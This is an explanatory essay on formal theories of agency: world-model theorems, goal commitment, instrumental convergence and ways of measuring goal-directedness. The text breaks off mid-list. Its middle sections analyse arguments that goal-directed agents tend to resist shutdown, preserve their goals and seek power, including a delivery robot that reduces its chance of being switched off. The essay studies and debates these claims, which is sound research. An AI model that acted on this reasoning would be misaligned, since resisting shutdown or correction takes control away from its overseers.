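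Levine explains the proof with a choice between two treatments. Suppose a standard drug cures 30% of all patients, while a new drug cures an unknown share *c* of patients who carry a certain gene and none of the others. No one can see who carries the gene, but an experimenter controls the proportion of carriers, *α*, and tells the agent what it is. As the experimenter raises *α* from zero, the agent prescribes the standard drug until *α* reaches 0.5, then switches to the new one. An optimal agent switches where the drugs do equally well, so the experimenter can work out that 0.5 × *c* = 0.3, and therefore *c* = 0.6, without seeing any patient's results.

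Richens and Everitt proved that an observer who repeats this with enough mixtures of interventions can recover the whole causal network behind the agent's score, including which variables affect which and with what probabilities. If the agent has no regret under any of the mixtures, the recovered network is exact. If it has a little regret, the errors grow in proportion to it, and weak causal links may be lost. They proved the converse too, that an approximate causal model is enough to find policies with low regret. To see how the errors grow in practice, they simulated 1,000 random environments, each with two hidden yes-or-no variables, and reconstructed the networks from the agents' choices.

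The theorem has demanding assumptions. The observer must already know the agent's goal, since inferring it is a harder problem. The agent must cope with interventions on every variable that affects its score, including hidden ones, which is far more than a heating controller needs to do. And its action must not change the environment variables on which its score depends. Diagnosing a patient fits this condition, but walking through a building doesn't, because each step changes where the next one starts. The theorem also has exceptions in finely balanced environments. For example, if a variable affects only the spread of the agent's score and not its average, an optimal agent can ignore it.

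### Many goals in one world

Richens and colleagues kept the environment fixed and varied the goal. Their agent acts in a single world with finitely many states, all of them visible. Each action has fixed probabilities of leading to each state, and the agent can get from any state to any other. Its goal-conditioned policy takes a goal and the history so far and returns an action. The simplest goals are to reach some state or take some action now, at the next step or eventually. Longer goals put several of these in order, and the number of sub-goals is the goal's depth, *n*. A goal can also offer alternatives, such as requiring a maintenance robot to either repair a machine through a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault.

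The definition allows imperfect agents. For every goal up to depth *n*, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − *δ* times the best possible chance, where *δ* is its failure rate. If *δ* is 0.25 and the best policy achieves a goal 80% of the time, the agent must achieve it at least 60% of the time. The definition includes no axioms about preferences, so the objections to those axioms don't affect it.

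To recover the transition probabilities, an observer gives the agent either-or goals. Suppose pressing a worn button opens a door with unknown probability *P*. The agent has to press the button ten times and can aim for the door to open either at most *k* times or more than *k* times. Its first action must commit it to one of these goals, and each goal requires a different first action. The observer repeats the test with increasing values of *k*.

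If *P* is 0.7, the door has a 65% chance of opening more than six times, so at *k* = 6 an optimal agent aims for "more than". It has only a 38% chance of opening more than seven times, so the agent switches to "at most" at *k* = 7. Dividing 7 by the ten presses gives an estimate of 0.7. An agent with a failure rate of 0.5 may choose the worse option when the two options' chances are fairly close, so its switch could come at 6, 7 or 8. It couldn't come at 5 or 9, because the agent would then have chosen an option with less than half the other's chance of success.

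Each press adds two sub-goals, one for reaching and pressing the button and one for the result. The commitment at the start adds another, so ten presses make a goal of depth 21. More presses give a better estimate *P̂*, and Richens and colleagues proved that

|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √[2*P*(1 − *P*) ÷ ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*))]

For *P* = 0.5 and an agent that never falls short of the best policy (*δ* = 0), the error is at most √(0.5 ÷ 50) = 0.1 at depth 51 and √(0.5 ÷ 200) = 0.05 at depth 201. Halving this bound takes about four times the depth. The bound still applies, but is weaker, when the agent often fails. If it manages only a tenth of the best possible success rate (*δ* = 0.9), the bound at depth 201 is about 0.16, and reaching 0.05 takes a depth of 2,001. Near-optimal agents have smaller errors than the formula suggests, shrinking roughly as *δ*/√*n* + 1/*n*.

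The agent can reach all its goals as reliably as the theorem requires without having learned that a rare event ever happens. For example, if *P* is 0.001, the bound at depth 201 is about 0.003, three times the probability.

The formula gives no useful bound at depth 1, and a second theorem explains why. An agent whose goals all concern the next state needs to know which action is most likely to get it there, but not how likely. If one button opens the door 90% of the time and another 80%, the agent presses the first, and it would do the same if the figures were 20% and 10%. Richens and colleagues proved that even an optimal agent of this kind reveals nothing about the size of any single transition probability. The agent in the clinic also made only one decision, but the experimenter could compare the new drug with known odds by changing *α*. A one-step agent only compares one unknown probability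 with another. In the button questions, the long series of presses takes the place of the known odds.

Richens and colleagues tested the extraction on random worlds with 20 states and five actions. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random experience, ten agents for each amount, and asked them a simpler kind of either-or question. The mean error in the recovered probabilities was 0.171 for agents with 500 steps of experience and goal depths up to 10. It fell to 0.031 with 10,000 steps and depths of 200 or more. Deeper questions hardly helped with the least experienced agents, whose error was still 0.155 at depth 600, presumably because most of the remaining error was in what the agents had learned. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption, but the method still worked when average performance was good. The extraction procedure used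 only the agents' choices, but the agents planned with an explicit model that they had learned. The experiment therefore shows that the procedure can recover a model known to be there, but doesn't test the more interesting case of an agent designed without one.

Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no model-free path to general agents. This conflicts with Brooks less than it seems to, because a robot that wanders around and avoids obstacles would fail nearly all the button questions, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. The questions are also unusual goals. They are close to bets on how often the door will open, so we would expect an agent that bets well to have information about this. The theorem adds that the information must be precise, and that about *n* such questions are enough to recover each probability, whatever the agent is made of.

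### Random choices, hidden states and memory

Many real agents act partly at random, see only part of their surroundings and fail completely at some tasks. Work published in 2026 extends the theorem to such agents, usually by making some other assumption instead.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) allows random policies as long as *δ* is below one half. This limit is needed because an agent that answered every either-or question by tossing a coin would achieve at least half the best possible success rate while knowing nothing. Below the limit, the error still shrinks as 1/√*n*, but with larger constants. Cifuentes also found that simpler questions are enough for agents that don't act at random. The observer can ask the agent to choose between one success and a run of failures. If the door opens one time in five, a single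 opening (20%) is less likely than seven failures in a row (21%) but more likely than eight (17%), so the agent's choice switches between seven and eight, which lets the observer estimate *P*. With these questions the error shrinks faster, roughly as (log *n*)/*n*.

Cifuentes then proved that the theorem for random policies survives when states are hidden, even if all of them look the same to the agent. For example, an agent in total darkness could answer the button questions by betting on the number of openings and then moving at random. Since there is no time limit, it will eventually reach the button often enough. The agent must know *P* to bet well, but it never needs to know where it is or whether it has succeeded. The result depends on stating the goals in terms of the true states. If the goals concern only what the agent observes, and every state gives the same observation, the best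 policy is the same whatever the probabilities are, so nobody can recover them from it.

Nayebi avoids this difficulty by asking the agent to predict its future observations. Each question is a bet on whether some event will be observed after a given series of actions. The agent's regret only has to be low on average, and its choices may be random. If an event has an 80% chance, betting against it wins a quarter as often as betting on it, which is a regret of 0.75. An agent whose average regret on such bets is 0.05 can make the wrong bet at most 7% of the time. Low regret shows that the agent can predict only if the questions vary enough. If "yes" were nearly always the right answer, an agent could do well by always saying yes, much as the good regulator could leave the switch alone.

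These bets show only which result the agent treats as more likely, so an agent would bet the same way on a 60% chance as on a 90% chance. To recover the probability itself, Nayebi has the agent choose between the event and a lottery with known odds, then varies the odds, as the experimenter did in the clinic. With ten evenly spaced lotteries and no regret, the typical error is at most 0.05. An average regret of 1% raises that limit to 0.15. Nayebi also proves that even a perfect set of transition probabilities does not determine the answers to some causal questions. For example, an agent might know that each of two drugs cures half of all patients without knowing whether they cure the same half.

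An agent also needs memory when some of the world's state is hidden from it. Suppose two histories end in the same observation but call for opposite bets. An agent whose memory doesn't distinguish them must bet the same way in both cases and will often be wrong in one of them. Nayebi used this to derive a lower bound on regret. In *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026) proved a similar result for agents that must act in several environments without being told which one they are in. If two environments require different actions at the same place, a near-optimal agent must reach that place with a different memory in each environment.

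They illustrated this with a small grid world that resembles the rewired thermostat. A corridor leads to a fork, and the agent must reach either the upper or the lower end. In one version, the "up" and "down" controls are swapped, and the agent has to find this out by trying them. A neural network without memory reached the correct end only 19% of the time, worse than the 50% it would get by picking an arm, because it often stayed near the fork until time ran out. Networks with memory succeeded 75% to 88% of the time, while a memoryless network that received the control setting as an input always succeeded. Another network had both memory and the control setting but still scored only 78%, so the shortfall of the networks with memory probably comes partly from the difficulty of training.

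Yamin and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to identify the setting from each network's internal activity. It did no better than chance when a network first arrived at the fork. After the network had tried one arm and come back, the classifier was right at least 97% of the time for networks with memory and 50% for the one without. A separate program used the internal activity of one network with memory to predict the next state at the fork. Its error rate was 17%, compared with 46% for always guessing the most common state. A second theorem gives conditions under which such predictions are possible, but it assumes that the memory can already predict the value of a rich set of one-step test goals, which is close to assuming the conclusion.

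### What "contain" means

Zhu (2026) observes in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* that researchers use "world model" for video generators, learned simulators and predictors of an action's effects, and that even a policy can be seen as implicitly containing one. In the theorem of Richens and colleagues, the model is a set of transition probabilities, and the agent contains it in the sense that the agent's policy determines those probabilities to within the stated error.

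The model is more than a convenient description of the agent, because the extraction procedure yields the world's true probabilities. These must come from the policy, since the procedure is the same for every agent and world that meets the assumptions and has no other source of information about the world. If an agent is competent only by the standards of its own mistaken model, the procedure recovers that model instead. By contrast, attributing beliefs and a utility function to a system that acts completely at random, or a utility function to a stone, would reveal nothing about its surroundings.

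But an observer can infer a fact from an agent's policy even when the agent doesn't store that fact anywhere. In the tiger problem, anyone who knows the scores can estimate how reliable the agent's hearing is from how long it keeps listening, although the agent itself needs only a counter and a threshold fixed in advance.

This kind of shortcut becomes impractical for an agent with a very wide range of goals. Cifuentes calculates that the number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with depth, so no machine could store a separate answer for each one. The worlds in the extraction experiments have only 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 transition probabilities, from which an agent could work out every answer. This is a good reason to expect capable agents to store something like a model, but it is an argument about storage space and doesn't follow from the theorems. An agent might also compress its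 answers in some other way.

The theorems also do not show that an agent consults a model when it acts. Richens and colleagues say that theirs proves only that the policy encodes one, and Levine makes the same point about the 2024 theorem. To find out more, researchers have to look inside the system. They can train a probe to read the state of the world from a network's internal activity, then alter that activity and check whether the network behaves as if the world had changed. A successful probe alone is weak evidence that the network uses the information, and some of the probe's success may come from its own training rather than from what the network encodes.

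None of these proofs involves conscious experience. Nayebi shows that an agent facing changing conditions needs lasting internal variables to track them, and compares these variables to the way emotions influence behaviour, but makes no claim about consciousness. A person, a planning program and an enormous table of stored answers could all give the same answers to the button questions, and the observer would recover the same value of *P* from each.

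## Why does sticking to one goal produce planning, subgoals and resistance to interference?

Long before anyone proved theorems about world models, biologists and philosophers usually described goal-directed behaviour by two features: persistence, which means returning to a course after a disturbance, and plasticity, which means reaching the same end from different starting points. Babcock and McShea, in *Agency as Internal Control*, take both from the philosopher Ernest Nagel and find them in the dung beetle, which hurries its ball of dung away from the pile before another beetle can steal it. The beetle goes over a stone or an experimenter's hand and carries on in the same direction, wherever on the pile it started.

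In 1950 Gerd Sommerhoff, a theoretical biologist, gave a more exact version, in which behaviour is directed at a goal if, had the circumstances been different, it would have differed in just the way needed to reach that goal. But a marble in a bowl seems to pass such tests, since it ends up at the bottom wherever we release it. Nagel answered this objection by requiring that the disturbance and the response be able to vary independently. A heater can be on or off at any room temperature until someone connects a thermostat, whereas the marble's position always fixes the force on it.

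Babcock and McShea prefer to include such cases. They count a rock falling down a well as minimally goal-directed but not as an agent, because the gravity guiding it is external. An *E. coli* bacterium swimming towards food controls its own flagellum, so they attribute a little agency to it. On their account, goal-directedness requires no intentions, let alone experience.

Persistence and plasticity do not show that a system plans. Sourbut (2022), in *Breaking Down Goal-Directed Behaviour*, observes that the process that produced a system can give it reflexes that look deliberate and work in typical surroundings. Dung beetles, for example, steer by polarised light from the sky. When experimenters fitted them with shields that blocked their view overhead, they could no longer find their way from the dung pile.

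### Goals that an agent will not drop

A thermostat keeps its goal because it has no means of changing it. An agent that can give up goals needs some rule for when to do so, and Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Intention Is Choice with Commitment*, proposed one. An agent has a persistent goal *p* if:

- it has the goal that *p* will be true at some point, and believes that *p* is not true now; and
- it will keep this goal at least until it believes that *p* is true or that *p* will never be true.

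The wording of Cohen and Levesque's definition avoids a puzzle from the AI researcher Drew McDermott. A hero plans to rescue Nell, who is tied to a railway line. He is sure his plan will work, so he concludes that Nell will be safe and drops the goal of rescuing her before acting. Under the definition, he has to keep the goal until he believes she is already safe.

Cohen and Levesque also imagine a household robot whose owner asks for a beer and then says never mind, but the robot brings it anyway. The definition does not allow the robot to stop, because it has not delivered the beer and does not believe that delivery is impossible. Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, call such an agent fanatically committed. An agent with a relativised commitment may also drop the goal when it stops believing some further condition, such as that the owner wants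 a beer. The fanatical robot shows a simple form of resistance to interference, which requires only a rule about when to stop.

An ideal POMDP agent does not need to commit to a plan, because it can work out the best action afresh at every step. The philosopher Michael Bratman argued that people commit themselves because they have limited time to think. Reconsidering a whole journey at every junction would take too long, so people settle on a partial plan and fill in the details later. In Bratman's account, intentions give the agent problems to solve, such as how to get to the station, and rule out conflicting options, such as lunch across town. They also lead the agent to check whether an action worked and to try again if it did not. The argument needs an agent with goals, beliefs and too little time, and it does not depend on how deciding feels.

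### One delivery, several subgoals

Suppose a robot has to take a parcel to a clinic that closes in 60 minutes. After 10 minutes it reaches a bridge and finds it closed. A machine that only replayed a list of movements would be stuck, but this robot has a persistent goal and does not believe delivery is impossible, so it has to replan. Its map shows another bridge, which has a 70% chance of being open, and a ferry, which has a 50% chance of running. Either route takes 40 minutes, so there is time to try only one.

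If the robot heads straight for the other bridge, it succeeds 70% of the time. If it first spends two minutes checking both routes, it fails only when neither is available, which happens 0.3 × 0.5 = 15% of the time. Its chance of success therefore rises to 85%. Its battery will last only another 30 minutes, so it must also stop for five minutes to charge. Checking, charging and travelling take 47 of the 50 minutes left. Information and electricity aren't part of the goal, but they become subgoals because of facts about the town and the robot. The robot would need them equally if it were carrying the parcel the other way.

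If there is also a 10% chance that someone switches the robot off on the way, its chance of success falls from 85% to 76.5%. If delivery is its whole objective, its world model includes the switch, and some easy action would make a shutdown less likely, taking that action raises its expected utility. The switch enters the robot's calculations in the same way as the closed bridge, so the robot need not fear being switched off. Each of the three conditions is necessary. For example, the incentive disappears if the objective assigns no value to a delivery that the owner has called off.

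### Instrumental convergence and orthogonality

Electricity, information and staying switched on would help with many goals besides deliveries. Omohundro (2008) used similar reasoning in *The Basic AI Drives* to argue that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to improve themselves, acquire resources, and protect both themselves and their utility functions. He called these tendencies drives and expected them to be present "unless explicitly counteracted". One of his examples is a chess-playing robot that resists being turned off, although nobody programmed it to.

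In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argues that some instrumental goals would raise an agent's chances of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He calls this the instrumental convergence thesis. He also defends the orthogonality thesis, that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. On this view, even a very intelligent agent would not necessarily conclude that it should not want power.

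The POMDP model makes orthogonality look plausible, because the utility function is separate from the world model and the search for a policy. If we reverse the scores for the two doors in the earlier game, the same calculation leads the agent to listen and then open the other door. But a very simple machine could not represent a complicated goal, and an agent that wanted to be stupid would not stay intelligent for long. Anyone who thinks that understanding morality necessarily motivates a person to follow it will reject the thesis altogether. Even if the thesis is true, it covers only which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not which goals training tends to produce.

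Bostrom's thesis infers what an agent will do from what would help it. Thorstad (2026) objects to this inference in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. Money would help with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. In the formal model, all these values belong in the utility function, so an agent will pursue something useful only if nothing else in that function counts heavily against doing so. Thorstad adds that predictions of catastrophe require the much stronger claim that many agents would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently.

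An agent usually has reason to preserve its goal, because if someone changes it, the agent's later self will work towards something else, which is usually bad by its current objective. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) objects that an agent that abandons a goal does not fail to take the means to a goal it has, since it no longer has that goal. This may show that rationality does not require an agent to keep its goals, but a POMDP agent still chooses today's action by the utility it now assigns to the whole future, including what it will do after any change. It will therefore choose to prevent the change if doing so sacrifices little utility, whether or not giving up the goal later would be irrational.

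The premises so far concern goals, predictions and choices. *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) states that an argument of this kind requires goal-directedness but not sentience. Clark's version also assumes complete preferences, and he notes that Thornley has proposed building agents with incomplete preferences so that they will not resist shutdown.

### Counting goals

To test the claim that most goals favour keeping options open, suppose an agent can go left or right. Left leads to a single end state, A. Right leads to a hallway where the agent can choose B, C or D. We draw the values of the four end states independently from one continuous distribution, so each is equally likely to be the best. For an agent that cares only about where it ends up, going right is therefore the best choice with probability 3/4. With *n* end states on the right, the probability is *n*/(*n* + 1).

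Independence is not essential. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) uses a version of Pac-Man in which the player can die at once or survive to reach a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to these three outcomes. Death is best in two of them and a fruit is best in four. Each assignment that makes death best can be turned into two that make a fruit best, by swapping death's utility with either the cherry's or the apple's.

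Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, built a general theory on such swaps. They defined the power of a state *s* as how well an optimal agent could do from there, averaged over a range of reward functions:

POWER(*s*) = ((1 − *γ*) ÷ *γ*) × E[*V*\*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)]

*V*\*(*s*) is the highest total reward the agent can expect from *s* onwards, with the reward at each later step multiplied by another factor of *γ*, a number between 0 and 1. Subtracting *R*(*s*) removes the reward for already being in *s*, which the agent can't affect, and the fraction puts the result on a per-step scale. If each state's reward is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, a state the agent can never leave has a power of 0.5. The hallway has a power of 0.75 because the agent can settle in the best of three such states.

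Turner and colleagues proved that if the options available from one state include a relabelled copy of all those available from another, the first state gives the agent at least as much power for most reward functions. "Most" means that among all the ways of shuffling rewards between states, at least as many favour the state with more options as favour the other. Under some further conditions, moving towards more options is also optimal for most reward functions. Models often represent shutdown as a state with no exit. An agent that maximises its long-run average reward can usually get more reward by ending up in a different state, so Turner and colleagues conclude that such agents tend to avoid being shut down.

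The agents in these proofs have a reward function, a finite world that they can see completely, and a perfect policy. The proofs do not assume that the agents have experiences or a desire to dominate. Power here means only being well placed to get what one wants, which need not disadvantage anyone else. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, imagines a group of friends ordering pizza who are all so deferential that any of them could decide the toppings, so each has absolute power. But when agents want different things and will not defer, one agent's power will usually limit another's.

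The effect is weaker when the agent is short-sighted or its goals are easy to satisfy. If the hallway has its own reward, drawn in the same way, an agent that cares only about the next step compares the hallway with A and goes right half the time. Now suppose the agent only distinguishes acceptable end states from unacceptable ones, and each end state has a 90% chance of being acceptable. About 90% of the time, it can reach an acceptable state by going either way. If it chooses at random in those cases, it goes right only 55% of the time overall.

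Imperfect policies are less of a problem for the theorem because Turner and Tadepalli replaced optimality with a property they call retargetability. Suppose that whenever a decision procedure chooses death, there are *n* ways of swapping its settings around that would make it choose survival instead, and that these swaps always produce different settings. Then at least *n* times as many settings lead to survival as to death. The procedure can be as crude as one of their examples, which takes a number from 1 to 6 and chooses death only if the number is 1. A procedure that chooses death whatever its settings are is not retargetable, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

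### When options are hard to compare

In the left-or-right example, the agent knows exactly where each choice leads, but real choices differ in how much they leave to chance. In *Instrumental Convergence?*, Gallow imagines an artificial agent, Sia, with randomly selected desires. Sia is somewhat biased towards actions that offer more choices later, because more contingency plans begin with those actions. But she is also somewhat biased against them, because they make the future less predictable. Gallow does not know which bias will be stronger in a given decision. Clark reports that Gallow also found no reason to think Sia's choices are more likely than not to promote her own survival.

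These results depend on how we spread probability over possible goals, which Gallow identifies as the point to challenge. Tarsney therefore assumed very little about the distribution, mainly that it treats all outcomes alike and rules out no pattern of preferences. He proved that an agent with randomly generated goals is more likely to choose one situation over another if the first lets it do everything the second does, and more. Survival roughly fits this description, because a living agent can usually bring about the same results as a dead one by doing nothing. Free information never reduces an agent's options, because the agent can ignore what it learns.

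Most real choices open some possibilities and close others. Suppose there are three outcomes, and an agent can either rule one out, leaving the others equally likely, or raise the chance of one to 60%, leaving the others at 20% each. An agent that accepts every outcome but one prefers to rule that one out, which raises its chance of success from 80% to 100%. An agent that values only one outcome prefers to raise its chance, because 60% is better than 50%. Tarsney proved from a case like this that no measure of power can rank every pair of situations and still predict what agents with unknown goals will tend to choose. He stresses one exception, near-absolute power, which would let an agent bring about almost anything. An agent would find such power attractive whatever its goal, unless its alternatives were already very good or seeking the power had serious drawbacks.

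### Trained goals are not random draws

Training influences an AI system's goals, so they aren't random. Krakovna and Kramar (2023) tried to account for this in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*. They considered every reward function for which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal, and assumed the agent learns one of them. In the video game CoinRun, for example, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so both "reach the coin" and "reach the end" fitted what the agent did. When researchers later put the coin elsewhere, the agent ignored it and went to the end.

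Krakovna and Kramar then put the agent in a new situation from which it cannot return to any state it visited in training. It can either shut down or go on to states that it can keep revisiting. Training has not constrained the rewards in any of these states, so swapping the rewards between states produces another goal that fits the training equally well. If the agent is patient enough and there are *n* states it can keep revisiting, then under at least *n* out of every *n* + 1 such goals, the agent does best by avoiding shutdown, leaving aside ties. That is at least 75% of goals with three states, as in the left-or-right example, and at least 99% with 99 states.

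The proof again relies on a random draw, because it assumes that every goal compatible with training is equally likely. Krakovna and Kramar list this among the assumptions they would like to see relaxed. This assumption is strong, because learned goals usually connect new situations with old ones. The CoinRun agent generalised wrongly, but it learned one of two natural readings of its training rather than an arbitrary set of values for places it had never seen.

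Thorstad makes the same point with a choice between helping an old lady across the street and robbing her. He values helping at 1 and robbing at −100. Someone could have the reverse values, but that does not mean he could easily have had them. If we add blackmail and murder to his options, most ways of reassigning his values among the options favour a crime, yet he is no more likely to commit one.

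He also shows how much the count depends on how a modeller divides up the world. If we replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can move around in but never leave, and where it only counts sheep, the same theorem implies that most reward functions favour Dreamland. In the left-or-right example, if we split A into nine versions that differ only in the colour of a light on the switched-off machine, the left has nine end states and the right has three, so left is best 75% of the time. We could object that an agent would value all nine about equally, but then we would also need a reason to treat B, C and D as independent, and the theorem doesn't supply one.

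Thorstad's objection defeats the inference that what is true of most possible goals is probably true of a particular agent's goal, but it doesn't show that training will reliably produce agents that accept shutdown. Whether agents accept shutdown depends on what they learn. If a learned objective gives no weight to the owner's change of mind, the delivery robot's calculation still applies.

### Which agents would pursue large-scale goals?

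The delivery robot has reason to charge its battery but none to acquire a power station, because its goal ends when the clinic closes. The AI researcher Richard Ngo has proposed six traits that together would make a system pursue large-scale goals, each of which comes in degrees:

- Self-awareness: it understands that it is part of the world and that its behaviour affects the world.
- Planning: it considers a wide range of possible courses of behaviour, including long ones.
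- Consequentialism: it chooses between plans by the value of their outcomes.
- Scale: its choices take account of effects that are far away or a long time off.
- Coherence: it is internally unified in carrying out the plan it judges best.
- Flexibility: it adapts its plans as circumstances change.

A system could be highly intelligent and lack several of these traits. One trained only to answer questions might have a detailed model of the world that does not include itself, so it could not reason about its own shutdown. Ngo argues that such traits will not appear unless training selects for them. He also expects economic pressure to select for them, because a system that can run a long project is worth more than one that only answers questions about it.

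Nobody trains systems on tasks that last for centuries, so a goal on that scale would have to grow out of smaller ones. Ngo thinks this could happen because it happened to people. Evolution did not select people for caring about events centuries away on the other side of the world, but some now devote their lives to them. The human case is an uncertain guide, because evolution also gave people a direct desire for power, and it is hard to tell how much of their pursuit of power comes from working out that it would be useful. The content of the goal also matters, since a system with all six traits might never seek influence if its goal was to remain subordinate to people.

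Ngo defines self-awareness, the only trait on the list that sounds like a kind of consciousness, so that the delivery robot has some of it as soon as its predictions include its own battery and off switch.

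## How can goal-directedness be measured from behaviour?

Traits like planning and coherence come in degrees, and two observers can easily disagree about how much of them a system has. Researchers who want to quantify goal-directedness have usually started from prediction. They calculate how well the assumption that a system pursues some objective predicts its behaviour, and compare this with how well a rival explanation does. The idea comes from Dennett, who described three strategies, or "stances", for predicting what a system will do.

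### Three ways to predict a chess program

We take the physical stance when we predict a system's behaviour from the state of its parts and the laws of nature. This works well for a rock sliding down a slope. Lancaster University's *The Intentional Stance* points out that it would be possible in principle for a computer running a chess program, but a huge task. We take the design stance when we assume that a system will do what its maker built it to do. Someone who knows what a clock is for can predict what it will show in 15 minutes without studying its springs. Someone who has the chess program's code can work out its reply to any move, unless the machine breaks down.

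We can predict a chess program's move from the intentional stance by treating the program as a rational player that wants to win and knows where the pieces are, and then working out what move such a player would make. An opponent can do this without seeing the code, and against a strong program it is often the only practical method. The method can fail, for example when a bug makes the program give away its queen whenever it castles. The design stance works better in that case.

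Dennett, in *True Believers*, contrasts two views of belief. On one view, having a belief is like having a virus, an objective fact about a person's insides that an observer can only guess at. On the other, it is more like having talent or style, which depends on how we interpret what the person does. Dennett takes something from both, holding that beliefs are real but can be confirmed only by treating a system as a believer and seeing whether the predictions succeed. This requires no information about the system's experiences. If a person and a program made the same moves in the same games, a purely behavioural measure would give them the same score, whatever either felt. Whether such a score is objective is disputed.

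### Agent or device?

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turns the choice between the physical and intentional stances into a calculation, leaving out the design stance. It describes a device by a rule that links inputs to outputs, and an agent by the objective it pursues. A falling stone is better described as a device, because Newton's laws explain why it follows a parabola and a desire to reach the ground does not. The thermostat is borderline, because "start heating if the room is too cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. A system that only reacts can still count as an agent. For example, the Go program AlphaGo contains a neural network that can pick strong moves without searching ahead. Describing this network as a device takes a long list of seemingly arbitrary numbers, so it is simpler to describe it as an agent whose objective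 is to win.

The observer starts with a list of possible devices and a list of possible goals, and gives each item a weight. For every device, the observer works out how probable the recorded actions would be, given the inputs the system received. The weighted average of these probabilities is *D*, and the same average for the goals is *G*. If the observer thinks at the outset that an agent and a device are equally likely, Bayes's rule gives:

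*P*(agent) = *G* ÷ (*G* + *D*)

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four balloons, coloured red, green, blue and magenta. A device chooses its next move based only on its last move and what is in front of it, which can be a wall, an empty square or one of the balloons. That makes 24 situations with four possible moves in each, so there are 4²⁴, or about 280 trillion, fixed rules. An agent has one of only four goals, one for each balloon. Both devices and agents may make mistakes. An agent takes a best move with probability 1 − *ε*, and the calculation averages over every error rate *ε* from 0 to 1.

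Suppose the triangle takes ten steps to the right along an empty corridor, towards the red balloon and away from the others. An agent with an error rate of *ε* would do this with probability (1 − *ε*)¹⁰, which averages 1/11 over all values of *ε*. Red is one of four equally weighted goals, so *G* is about 1/44. A device would be in the same situation at every step, with an empty square ahead after a move to the right. It would move right ten times with probability 1/286, averaged over all possible odds for the four moves. The probability that the triangle is an agent is therefore (1/44) ÷ (1/44 + 1/286), or about 87%. The calculation would give the same result for a wind-up toy car pointing at the balloon.

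Longer records give clearer results, most of which look right. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the device explanation was hundreds of millions of times more probable. The device explanation was also more probable for a triangle that turned whenever it met a wall, although we could describe that triangle as wanting to avoid walls. For one that went straight to the magenta balloon, the odds favoured an agent by about 940 to 1. Another took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon when 36 would have been enough, but the odds still favoured an agent by nearly 100,000 to 1. The detours mattered less than the fact that simple reactions would have had difficulty producing the route.

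In another run, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards the green one. When agents had to keep a single goal, the device explanation won easily. When Orseau and colleagues let agents change goals occasionally, with a probability of 1/(*t* + 1) at step *t*, the agent explanation won just as easily for the same behaviour.

The method also compares only two explanations, so it can favour one even when both fit the behaviour poorly. When a triangle moved at random for 100 steps, the method gave a 92% probability that it was a device, but only because the agent explanation fit worse. A model that gives all four moves equal odds at every step makes the triangle's moves about 20 times as probable as the device explanation does.

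Outside a toy grid, the observer needs a principled way to list all devices and all goals. Orseau and colleagues consider including every computable one and giving shorter programs more weight, as AIXI does. A device program can then contain a general planner with a goal plugged in, so describing an agent as a device adds at most the length of the planner to the description. This puts a fixed limit on the evidence for agency, however long the observer watches. They suggest also penalising programs that take a long time to run. This creates the opposite problem, because the penalty applies to planning by devices but not by agents, so everything may look like an agent. To correct for this, they double the penalty on the length of a goal. They offer this as one example of a correction, and a different one could change the classification in close cases.

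### A score for the mouse

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) replaced the choice between two categories with a score called maximum entropy goal-directedness. The method starts from a causal influence diagram, which is a set of variables joined by arrows from causes to effects. Some variables are decisions, some are utilities and the rest are left to chance. In the main example, a mouse sees a piece of cheese, which is equally likely to be on its left or its right, and moves left or right. The cheese's position affects the mouse's move, and the two together determine whether the mouse gets the cheese. The hypothesis is that the mouse is pursuing a utility of +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it.

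To test this, we need to know what behaviour the hypothesis predicts. If it predicted only perfect behaviour, a single mistake would refute it, so MacDermott and colleagues consider every level of success the mouse could have. For each level, they find the most random (highest-entropy) policy that achieves it. Using this policy assumes nothing about the mouse except how well it does. For a single decision, the policy chooses each action *d* with a probability proportional to *e*^(*βu*(*d*)), where *u*(*d*) is the action's expected utility. When *β* is 0, all actions are equally likely, and as *β* grows, the probability of choosing the better action approaches 1.

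The score depends on which of these policies best predicts what the mouse really does:

score = max over *β* of E[log *π*(*d*)] − log(1/*N*)

Here *π*(*d*) is the probability that the policy assigns to the mouse's actual move, and *N* is the number of options. The second term is the value that random guessing would give. For several decisions, the score is the sum of the differences for each one.

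Suppose the mouse heads for the cheese 80% of the time. The policy that best predicts the mouse does the same, so *e*^*β* ÷ (*e*^*β* + *e*^(−*β*)) = 0.8, which makes *β* = log 2. This policy's average log probability is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50. Random guessing gives log 0.5 = −0.69, so the mouse scores −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19. A mouse that always heads for the cheese is perfectly predictable, so its score is 0 + 0.69 = 0.69.

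These numbers measure evidence in natural-log units. After ten trials with the 80% mouse, the odds that it is pursuing the cheese rather than moving at random have typically risen by a factor of *e*^1.93, or about 7. Ten trials with the perfect mouse raise them by a factor of 2¹⁰ = 1,024.

MacDermott and colleagues prove three properties of the score:

- Changing the unit or the zero point of the utility function makes no difference.
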